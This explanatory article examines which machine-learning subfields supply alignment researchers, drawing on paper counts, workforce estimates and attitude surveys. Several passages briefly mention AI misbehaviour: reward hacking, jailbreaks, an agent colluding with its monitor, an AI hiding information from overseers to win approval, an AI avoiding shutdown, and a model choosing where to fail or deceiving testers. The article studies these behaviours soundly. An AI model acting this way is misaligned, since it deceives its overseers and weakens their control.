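# Which academic machine learning subfields alignment researchers come from

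## What counts as alignment research, and as a source of researchers?

Alignment research is technical work on getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result, as with a proof too long to read or a program too large to review. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the subject to the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more capable than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned those concerns into tasks that machine learning researchers could take up, such as preventing reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its objective, and supervising AI systems when human attention is scarce.

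Alignment research has drawn staff and ideas from older areas of AI, where researchers were already working on related questions. A source subfield is the academic area in which a researcher trained, or mainly published, before doing alignment research. Counting the researchers from each subfield requires a rule for who is an alignment researcher, and analysts who have written such rules disagree widely.

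### Intentions, preferences and values

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the aim of alignment as making systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats intentions and values as separate aims, because a person can state an intention clearly and still be wrong to have it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) raises the same concern about instructions and preferences, and adds that most alignment research has dealt with the wishes of a single operator. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles on value alignment and concluded that researchers often use the term imprecisely.

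Who counts as an alignment researcher depends on what a system is supposed to be aligned with. If alignment means respecting the values of everyone a system affects, then a researcher who studies whether a hiring model is unfair to women is doing alignment research. If it means carrying out the developer's intention, it is less clear whether the same work counts. But if a developer wants the model to treat men and women alike and it does not, the model fails to do what the developer intended. Read literally, an intent-based definition therefore includes part of fairness research, and that part is left out mostly by convention.

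Definitions written for practical purposes also differ. *Our priority research areas*, a funding guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers work on how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them. The first kind of work is usually called AI control, and it does not require the system to be aligned. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, covers work meant to prevent future systems from having large unintended bad effects, but leaves out policy, security and misuse.

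### The main agendas

An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own problem and methods, though the divisions are loose. Arb Research lists about 70 agendas, grouping papers that share methods, aims, or sometimes only leaders and collaborators. An older data-driven survey by Kirchner and colleagues, summarised in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), found only five clusters in the literature, one of which included interpretability, adversarial training and scalable oversight. Seven agendas are enough to compare the subfields.

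In reward modelling, developers train a model to predict human judgements of a system's outputs, then use the model's scores to train the system, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF works because, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains, people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one.

Scalable oversight deals with work that people cannot reliably judge without help. One well-known proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judge weighs the arguments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

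Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. The most ambitious, who work on mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer the computation into parts a person can describe, hoping to predict what the network will do in untested situations.

Robustness research studies how to keep a model's behaviour steady when inputs are strange or hostile. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a model misbehave. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

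Evaluation turns worries about a model into scored tests, such as a test of whether it can copy itself to another computer. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists hard cases, including behaviour that people cannot efficiently oversee and models that may try to deceive their testers.

Theory means proofs and formal models. Some theorists, including UK AISI's alignment team, look for guarantees that a training method would produce the right behaviour given enough data and computation. Others try to define agency mathematically.

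Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems and people can reach and keep mutually beneficial outcomes. It assumes a world with many systems and owners, where one worry is that an AI agent might collude with the AI monitoring it.

### The source subfields before language models

Most of the subfields that feed these agendas had settled questions of their own before anyone had a capable language model to study.

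| Source subfield | The question its researchers asked |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | How can an agent learn from rewards which actions pay off in the long run? |
| Natural language processing | How can a program translate, summarise, answer questions about or otherwise handle human language? |
| Adversarial robustness | Which small changes to an input make a classifier fail, and what training withstands them? |
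| Explainable AI (XAI) | Why did a model reach this decision, in terms that a user or regulator can follow? |
| Learning theory | When does good performance on training examples guarantee good performance on new ones? |
| Computational neuroscience | What do populations of neurons compute, and how can recordings of them show it? |
| Causal inference | What would happen if someone intervened, and when can data without an experiment tell? |
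| Fairness | Does a model treat some groups worse than others, and by which measure? |
| Multi-agent systems | How do several programs with separate goals coordinate or compete? |
| Game theory | What will players do when each one's best choice depends on the others' choices? |

The subfields overlap, since game theorists publish on multi-agent systems and much natural language processing now uses reinforcement learning. Someone with papers in two of the table's subfields has no single origin, so anyone counting researchers has to assign that person to one subfield or divide them between both.

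### People, methods and problems

A subfield can supply people, when researchers trained in it make alignment their main work. It can also supply methods (method transfer), when alignment researchers borrow its techniques but its own researchers stay in their field. And it can supply problems, when a question its researchers had already posed turns out to apply to AI systems.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* gives an example in which economics supplies both a method and a problem for alignment research. Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, can get good work from an agent with aims of its own. Carroll showed in 2015 that when the principal does not know everything the agent could do, the best contract is linear, meaning that the agent gets a fixed share of the output. The result assumes that the agent cannot do the principal severe harm, for example through sabotage,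 but an AI system might be able to. The institute therefore asks what arrangement is best without that assumption, when the principal must trade a lower chance of harm against a less useful system.

Learning theory has a similar limitation. Its guarantees usually allow a small rate of failure and treat failures as randomly distributed over the data, whereas UK AISI's alignment team has to worry about an advanced system that could choose where to fail.

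An economist and an alignment researcher could each work on the contract question for a year without meeting or changing fields. Citations and borrowed theorems are therefore poor evidence about which researchers moved between fields. They can show that an idea spread, but a subfield whose ideas appear throughout the alignment literature may still have supplied very few alignment researchers.

The opposite mistake is to count researchers as having moved into alignment when only their vocabulary has changed. Relabelling means describing existing work as safety or alignment without changing its question. For example, a researcher who spent years making image classifiers resist tampered pictures has relabelled if they now introduce the same experiments with a paragraph on AI safety. If they start asking whether a model would hide a capability from its testers, they have converted, because the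 question is new even if the tools are old.

Published papers give a rough idea of how often research mentions safety without making it a main aim. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. An initial screen kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and a closer reading removed 990 of them, a little under a third, because safety was only a side note. That fraction is uncertain because the screen deliberately kept doubtful cases, and a second model agreed only moderately with the study's model, after correction for chance, on which papers treated safety as a side note. Abstracts also don't show what researchers were working on five years earlier, so they can't show whether someone moved into safety research or relabelled existing work.

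### Conversion rate and share of the workforce

A subfield's conversion rate is the fraction of its researchers who later work mainly on alignment. Its share of the workforce is the fraction of alignment researchers who came from it. The two fractions have the same numerator but different denominators, so they can rank subfields in opposite orders.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 200 go on to work mainly on alignment, and a small field has 500, of whom 50 do. The large field's conversion rate is 2% and the small field's is 10%. If the alignment workforce is 400 people, the large field accounts for 50% of it and the small one for 12.5%. The two measures are tied together by size:

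$$\text{share} = \text{conversion rate} \times \frac{\text{researchers in the subfield}}{\text{alignment researchers}}$$

The large field has twenty times as many people as the small one, and they move into alignment at a fifth of the rate, so it supplies four times as many alignment researchers.

The shares help explain why alignment papers look so much like papers from some older field, while conversion matters more to an organiser deciding where to give a talk. But the conversion rate only reflects people who have already moved, and the 10% from the small field may be everyone there who was ever going to move.

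Both fractions are harder to compute from real data, because it is unclear when an author counts as a researcher in a field. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 people who wrote them, only 4,564, about 22%, had written two or more. Counting everyone with at least one paper therefore makes the field more than four times as large as requiring two, and the extra people are the least likely to work mainly on the subject.

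### Where the boundary falls

Fairness, explainability and jailbreak research all sit on the edge of alignment, and each is large enough to change the answer.

In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 44.6% of the papers are purely about safety, 45.9% are purely about ethics, and the rest are mixed. They treat the two as rival traditions within alignment, with safety concerned with how to keep a system to its objective and ethics with whose interests that objective represents. Counting ethics as alignment research would roughly double the size of the field. Adding only fairness research would increase it by about four fifths, since Silva confirmed 2,182 papers on safety and 1,778 on fairness and discrimination.

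Among the authors Roytburg and Miller studied, 18.3% had a mixed record of fairness and safety papers, rising to 51.0% among those with at least two papers. Part of the increase comes from the method, which labels authors by counting keywords, so a longer list of papers has more chances to include both kinds. Even so, a rule that sorts people into fairness researchers or safety researchers will be arbitrary for many of the more active ones.

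Explainability is hard to classify because similar papers can fall into different categories. Under Silva's rules, a study that gives general insight into how models represent or reason counts as safety, even if it uses a toy model. An explanation meant for the people affected by a decision counts as ethics, and an after-the-fact explanation of a narrow model counts as reliability. Silva compared these labels with those from Roytburg and Miller's earlier study for papers in both collections. Of the 344 that the earlier study had labelled as explainability, 44.5% counted as reliability under Silva's rules, 19.2% as safety, 18.3% as ethics, and the rest as general machine learning.

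Silva counts robustness work as reliability when the model attacked is a narrow vision system and as safety when it is a language model or an agent. A researcher who attacks image classifiers therefore enters the field when she uses the same method on a chatbot. That could easily be relabelling, judged by whether her research question changed, but Silva's rule counts it as safety either way. Arb Research's boundary is no clearer, because it excludes misuse but lists filters that block jailbreaks among its agendas.

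Together, such choices can lead two careful studies to broadly agree on which papers are about ethics but disagree widely on which are about safety. Silva gave the same label to 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, but to only 27.3% of the 1,882 they had classed as safety. Silva classed another 31.0% of those safety papers as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning, in some cases because the papers use "safe" in a different technical sense, as in reinforcement learning methods that act conservatively. Silva presents the definition of safety as a design choice, and this evidence supports that view.

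Totals depend on what is counted. For 2025, Silva puts safety at 6.4% of accepted papers, while *Brainrot* (2026) puts it at about 12%, using a broader list of topics and a somewhat different set of conferences. Much alignment work also never appears at a conference. Arb Research guesses that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, "in some sense", tune models at AI companies by optimising their outputs. Counting them as alignment researchers makes industrial engineers a large part of the field, but excluding them may leave out the main users of reward models.

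Suppose that 160 of the 200 people from the large invented field write jailbreaks. An analyst who excludes jailbreak work counts 40 people from the large field, a conversion rate of 0.4%, and 50 from the small one. The small field now leads on both count and conversion rate.

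## How many alignment researchers come from each subfield?

Nobody appears to have published a count of alignment researchers by the subfield they came from. There are estimates of how many people work in the field, counts of conference papers by topic, and surveys of where newer researchers work. None of these include what the researchers did before alignment, so a claim such as "a third of them come from reinforcement learning" is a guess. These sources do show roughly how large the group is and which parts of it would be hardest to trace.

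### The size of the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical AI safety workforce grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, counting two half-time researchers as one. The non-technical workforce, which covers subjects such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to roughly 500.

To get the 2025 figure, the author listed 70 organisations with the help of web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each did technical safety work. The 68 organisations that were still active had an estimated 620 such people in total. The author also fitted a curve to the years from 2010 to 2025, which gave a growth rate of 21% a year. That rate is probably too low, because the method seems to apply each organisation's current headcount to every year since it opened, which would overstate the size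 of the early field.

Readers objected that the estimate mostly counts staff at organisations known for safety work. It leaves out academics who work on alignment in ordinary computer science departments, as well as many Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put the centre's technical staff at about 18, but the list had 10. The list has only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Adding Arb Research's guess of 500 or more model-tuners, from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), would nearly double the total.

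The author also assigned each organisation a single category, such as interpretability, "LLM safety" or "RL safety", which describes its current work rather than the subfields its researchers came from. All 40 of Anthropic's people fall under interpretability, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for oversight, evaluations and control. The "RL safety" category contains three university groups with a total of 29 people. Someone who earned a doctorate in reinforcement learning and then joined Anthropic would count under interpretability.

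### What the conference papers are about

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three of the main machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes, including AI safety. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the work.

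The model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety research. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, with the steepest rise between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because that year's NeurIPS had not yet taken place. Including it would probably change the share little, since the three conferences have had similar shares so far.

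The table shows these results alongside those of Silva, who also included the main conferences in natural language processing and AI ethics. "Alignment training" means training methods meant to make a model behave as intended, and "safeguards" means protections such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Share | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) | Share |
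|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 19 | 0.9% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 37 | 1.7% |
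| All other topics | 195 | 8.4% | 181 | 8.3% |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of the safety papers in both counts, but the split between them differs. The first count divides them about evenly, while Silva has more than three red-teaming papers for every one on robustness. Using the robustness row to estimate how much alignment owes to the adversarial robustness subfield would therefore give 13% from the first count and 6% from Silva, mostly because the two sets of instructions label similar papers differently. The agreement on 25% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams used DeepSeek language models on titles and abstracts only, and many of the papers are the same.

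The totals also reflect the last two years more than the field's earlier history, because three quarters of the papers in the three-conference count date from 2025 and 2026. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

### Why the topics don't give origins

The main difficulty is that a paper's topic doesn't show which subfield a researcher came from. An interpretability paper may come from a former neuroscientist, a former computer vision researcher or a student who has never worked on anything else, and all three are counted in the same row. The rows also count papers, so a group that writes six papers in a year counts six times as much as a group that writes one long paper, and a company researcher who publishes nothing isn't counted.

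For two of the source subfields, fairness and explainable AI, the result follows from the classification rules. The three-conference count groups fairness with ethics, and explainable AI with truthfulness and reliability. Papers by a fairness researcher who keeps writing about fairness therefore never appear among the safety papers. If she switches to interpretability, her new papers do appear there, but the count doesn't show that she came from fairness.

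The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, so some agendas whose researchers publish there barely appear. It includes nine papers on AI control in eight years, although Arb Research names Redwood Research, UK AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on control. The count will therefore understate how many alignment researchers come from any subfield whose people moved mainly into control or agent foundations.

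RLHF causes the opposite problem, since much of the work on it may no longer count as safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events, grants and papers in the field's history, lists 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Its compiler thinks the number grew because RLHF had become standard machine learning practice. The three-conference count has 457 papers on alignment training across all eight years. Preprints and accepted papers are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many people who work on RLHF fall outside the safety class. If they counted as alignment researchers, the shares from reinforcement learning and natural language processing would probably be much larger.

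The three-conference analysis also searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and used a language model to verify the matches. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified match. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable full text did, or 16%. The analysis estimates that this search misses about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would still leave the 2026 figure below a fifth.

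The headcount and the paper count describe largely different people. The headcount covers staff at known safety organisations, while most of the papers come from people with no visible tie to those organisations or their funders. This second group probably includes many of the researchers who came from older subfields, as well as many who relabelled their work or wrote one safety paper and then returned to their usual subject.

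### What the surveys record

Published surveys of alignment researchers don't report which fields they came from. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), for example, describes a survey of about 125 researchers that recorded their employers, age, gender, seniority, political views and personality traits. Even if the results had included their fields, the sample might not be representative. Nearly all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, an online forum with close ties to the alignment community, which a robustness researcher who started working on jailbreaks at a university may never have read.

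MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, but this survey has no data on subfields either. It asked where alumni worked, whether they had received funding, what they had published and how the programme had helped. Most respondents in every cohort with usable data reported working at an AI safety organisation, though MATS warns that alumni who were doing well were more likely to reply. Some surveys of machine learning researchers do sort people by subfield, but they measure attitudes to alignment, not who moved into the field.

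In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 40% of 72 alumni of the first four programmes had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. Researchers usually acquire a subfield during a doctorate, which most of these alumni didn't have. Fellowship alumni are younger than the workforce as a whole, but this suggests that a fair number of alignment researchers didn't come from any older subfield, because alignment was the first research they did. A breakdown that forced everyone into one of the ten source subfields would hide these researchers.

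### How to take a census

Someone could build the missing count from public records, starting with a list of names. Arb Research names some of the people working on many of the agendas it covers. For some agendas it also estimates the number of staff, such as 10 to 50 for unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists the 35 laboratories and the individual researchers it used to collect safety papers. Author lists from the classified conference papers would add people outside the known organisations.

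None of these lists is ready to use. Arb Research's list repeats names across agendas, and its reviewers admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to write papers about. The 35 laboratories include Google Research and Meta, where most researchers work on something other than alignment. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, so adding co-authors to a list that started from safety organisations would make it more one-sided and reach few people from fairness research.

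A CV or publication list gives the simplest evidence of which subfield a researcher came from, through the subject of their doctorate or the papers they wrote before their first alignment paper. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) uses a researcher's first three papers on natural language processing to study how people enter that field, and a census of alignment researchers could use their first papers on any subject in the same way.

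The same study shows why the choice of categories matters. It compared researchers who had changed where they published with researchers who had not. It first sorted papers by the subfields in OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, which put about 74% of them under "Artificial Intelligence". By that measure both groups' topics barely changed, with a typical similarity of about 0.95 between their earlier and later mix of topics, where 1 means identical. Grouping the papers into finer clusters showed that the researchers who had moved changed topics clearly more than those who stayed. A census based on OpenAlex's subfields would give most alignment researchers the same origin and miss most moves into alignment.

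A census could adapt the method in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which labels each researcher's work in each year as AI, systems or theory and records a migration whenever the label changes between one active year and the next. Replacing those labels with the ten source subfields plus alignment would show who moved and when. But some apparent moves would only be ordinary drift in a researcher's topics. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measured how much authors' topics shift from one period to the next in five areas of AI. The typical author scored between 0.25 and 0.30 in all five, on a scale where 0 means no change. Software can't reliably tell drift or relabelling from a change of research question, so someone would have to read the papers.

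That is feasible, because the field is small enough to sample. If the workforce is about 600 people and a census-taker codes a random 200 of them, the margin of error on a subfield's share $p$ is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}\times\frac{600-200}{600-1}}$$

With a sample of 200 people, the margin of error for a subfield that supplies 20% of the workforce would be 4.5 percentage points either way. The sample could distinguish that subfield from one that supplies 10%. It couldn't rank the small subfields, because those that supply 3% and 2% would yield only about six and four people. Coding the sample would take 100 hours at half an hour per person, plus more for a second coder to check the first.

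The formula also assumes that the list of 600 is complete. This is the weakest assumption here, because people without a public CV or a known employer are the most likely to be missing. A census of alignment researchers would give only each subfield's share of the workforce. To get conversion rates, someone would also have to label the people who published in the older fields.

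## Which subfields are most receptive to alignment arguments?

Surveys of researchers' attitudes give some evidence about where alignment might find more people, though they can't show who has already moved into it. The most detailed data are from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and many of the groups surveyed are so small that chance could explain the differences between them.

### The Gates interviews

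In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the future of AI and its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and chose the other five from recommendations. About two thirds worked only in academia, 57 worked in the United States, and 38 were PhD students.

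Gates gave them two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The instrumental incentives argument was that such systems will have reason to avoid being shut off or restricted, which would stop them from reaching their goals. Gates's example was an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and gets it by leaving information out of a memo.

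*analyze transcripts*, the quantitative analysis of the interviews, found that 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. It counted 55 of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument as accepting it, and 55 of 91 for the instrumental incentives argument. These counts are generous because they include anyone who called an argument valid at any point, even if they also called it invalid. Since 58 people rejected the alignment argument at some point, at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it. Sceptics often said that normal AI development would solve the problem, or that people would catch failures in testing before release.

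### Results by subfield

Each researcher's area label is based on their website and Google Scholar profile. The table shows the percentage of each group that accepted each argument.

| Label | Alignment argument | Instrumental incentives | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 88% | 78% | 9 |
| Near-term safety and related | 82% | 71% | 17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70% | 58% | 19 |
| Deep learning | 65% | 68% | 25 |
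| Optimisation | 62% | 54% | 13 |
| Robotics | 62% | 50% | 8 |
| Applications or data analysis | 58% | 58% | 19 |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 50% | 56% | 9 |
| Mathematics or theory | 44% | 56% | 16 |
| Computer vision | 43% | 53% | 19 |
| Natural language processing | 42% | 55% | 11 |
| Computing | 33% | 67% | 6 |

The number of respondents differs slightly between the two arguments. Many researchers had more than one label, so the rows total 171 for fewer than 100 people.

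Gates came away wanting to talk to more researchers in inference and reinforcement learning, who seemed more sympathetic, and expected to be less interested in talking to those in optimisation and computer vision. Results were mixed for natural language processing and theory, but Gates thought researchers in both fields were worth approaching because their skills are useful in alignment. Gates also called the analyses by field chaotic and said readers should not trust them.

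The warning is fair. Only one person labelled "inference" rejected the alignment argument, and one more would have lowered the 88% by over ten points. The gap between reinforcement learning and NLP looks more solid, at 28 points, but if the two groups are treated as separate random samples, its margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{19}+\frac{0.42\times 0.58}{11}}\approx 0.36$$

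or 36 points either way. The true gap could therefore be very large, or NLP researchers could be slightly the more receptive of the two. The groups' rankings on the two arguments also agree only loosely, with a correlation of 0.55. Computing researchers were the least likely to accept the alignment argument and among the most likely to accept instrumental incentives.

Under a second set of labels, based on how the interviewees described their own work, acceptance of the alignment argument hardly changes for reinforcement learning (69%) or NLP (43%), and computer vision stays low at 38%. Acceptance in deep learning falls from 65% to 45%. The second set has no inference category, so it can't be used to check the figure for inference, which is the highest in the table.

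Optimisation researchers accepted the alignment argument slightly more often than the interviewees as a whole (62% against 58%). However, a smaller share of them had heard of alignment, and the analysis counted none of them as expecting advanced AI within 50 years.

Prior familiarity with AI alignment may explain part of the pattern. Researchers in inference and reinforcement learning were more likely than others to have heard of it before Gates called, and people who had heard of it were a little more likely to accept the argument. But 30 people accepted the argument without having heard of alignment before.

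The labels also fit the source subfields badly. Of the ten source subfields, only reinforcement learning and NLP have their own rows, and multi-agent systems and game theory have none. "Near-term safety and related" combines robustness, explainable AI and fairness with privacy and security. It also includes researchers who already worked on the safety of advanced AI, which would raise its score. The theory row covers more than learning theory, and the inference row may or may not include causal inference.

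### Interest in doing the work

Gates also tried to find out whether researchers would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested, and three already worked on it. But Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought that advanced AI would never arrive. If none of those who gave no answer were interested, the share would be 13 out of 97, or 13%.

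Accepting the alignment argument didn't predict interest in working on alignment. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in working on alignment or already doing so, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. The sceptics Gates did ask may have been unusually friendly. Still, NLP researchers, who were near the bottom of the table on the alignment argument, showed the most interest of any group in working on alignment, though only six of the 12 answered that question.

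Researchers mostly wanted to know whether there was an alignment project close to their current work. Gates's impression was that many of them took the question to be whether they had enough freedom to take on a related project, and that some assumed alignment meant ethics. Almost everyone who was potentially interested said they would need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often said they had other priorities or skills, or would first need to see examples of the risk in current systems. A subfield's interest may therefore depend partly on how many projects close to its work alignment researchers can offer, which may be one reason conversion rates differ.

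At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and got 82 replies. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take new action in their work. A lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean the person was persuaded. Only 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported one, compared with about 60% of the rest.

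None of the 12 researchers who reported taking new action had expressed interest in working on alignment during the interview, although 11 of the 13 who had expressed interest replied to the email. A quarter of those who had said no to alignment work reported new action. The numbers are small enough for this difference to be chance, but they give no reason to think that stated interest predicts action. Researchers in computational neuroscience or biology were the most likely to report new action, though there were only about ten of them. The email included no question about what the action was, so it could have been anything from reading a paper to changing research subject.

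### The AI Impacts survey of 2022

In a larger survey from the same year, the research project AI Impacts questioned 738 machine learning researchers between June and August 2022. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* broke down their answers to four questions by subfield. One question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present. The other three asked for the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and one of them specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. For these three, the analysis compared the fraction of each group that gave a probability of at least 5%.

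The subfield categories are "quite rough", according to the analysis. Gates sorted the respondents' specialities quickly by hand, and the analyst then kept only the first one for each person. Someone who listed robotics before reinforcement learning therefore counts only under robotics, but would count under both in the interview data. The "XAI" category combines explainable AI with fairness, ethical AI and short-term safety, so the results can't show whether explainability researchers differ from fairness researchers.

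In the analysis, three groups of researchers tended to be more sympathetic to alignment: those with five years' experience or less, those who took their first degree in North America, and those who had thought a lot about advanced AI or its effects on society. None of these groups is defined by subfield. A subfield full of PhD students could therefore look receptive because its members are early in their careers. Separating the effect of experience from that of subfield would require comparing researchers at the same career stage, and the interviews included too few people for that.

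### Newer surveys

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. It divided them into academics, industry staff and safety researchers, but not by subfield. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea behind Gates's second argument, that AI systems with very different goals will tend to share sub-goals such as self-preservation. The abstract describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of the idea, but the detailed results show that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it.

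The alignment problem was better known. About two thirds of the experts knew something about it beyond having heard of it, while only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it at all. The samples aren't equivalent, since about 9% of the experts were safety researchers, mostly recruited through a safety fellowship. But 70% of the academics also knew something about the problem, so awareness has probably risen since 2022, and the old differences in awareness between subfields may have shrunk.

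Field's survey also tested how people respond to the arguments. Participants rated statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the passages caused the increase. This result contrasts with the 51% who told Gates that an interview had lastingly affected their beliefs. A conversation may work better than a page of text, or people may overstate the effect when the interviewer is the one asking.

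AI Impacts published a newer round of its survey in September 2026, described on its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers date from December 2024, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the 2023 round. The median respondent also expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2059 in the 2022 round.

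These headline results combine all respondents, so they show that opinion shifted but not which subfields shifted most. The shift weakens the 2022 ranking, because the interviewees who expected advanced AI sooner were also more interested in working on alignment. NLP is the subfield most likely to have changed, since the analysis of the interviews counted nobody in NLP as expecting advanced AI within 50 years, and language models have since transformed the field.

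The new sample is large enough for a useful comparison. If its 1,580 respondents were spread evenly over ten subfields, each would have 158 people and a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with about 30 points for Gates's 11 NLP researchers. But a larger sample doesn't remove self-selection. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of recipients replied. In the 2023 round, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about the mix of respondents. Still, two subfields can have the same response rate even if mostly worried people reply in one and a cross-section replies in the other. If worried people were over-represented equally in every subfield, the percentages would be too high but the order of the subfields would probably be right.

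Researchers' moves into alignment jobs could distort this order. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six academic venues, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less there. Some of the researchers most worried about AI have presumably left their old subfields for safety teams at these companies. A subfield that many people had left this way would then look less receptive than it had been, because they would be missing from the survey.

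## What does reinforcement learning supply?

Reinforcement learning gave alignment research the training method behind RLHF and names for several ways that method goes wrong. Researchers in the subfield train an agent, a program that observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, to earn as much reward as it can over time. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

Reinforcement learning works well when someone can write down the right reward, which is often difficult. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt would maximize its reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Familiarity with such cases may be one reason reinforcement learning researchers were among the more receptive groups in Gates's interviews, though the samples were small.

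### From demonstrations to preferences

One response was to infer the reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that an agent was acting well and asked what reward it was pursuing. The answer is never unique, because a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good and so fits whatever the agent did. Many less trivial rewards fit too, so Ng and Russell chose the one that most favoured the observed behaviour over the alternatives.

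*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with teaching robots this way. A robot that adopts the reward of someone who wants coffee will want coffee for itself, but this is easy to fix. The harder problem is that the method assumes people act efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and efficient behaviour often teaches poorly. For example, someone teaching a robot to make coffee should show it where the spare supplies are, even though this takes longer.

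"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

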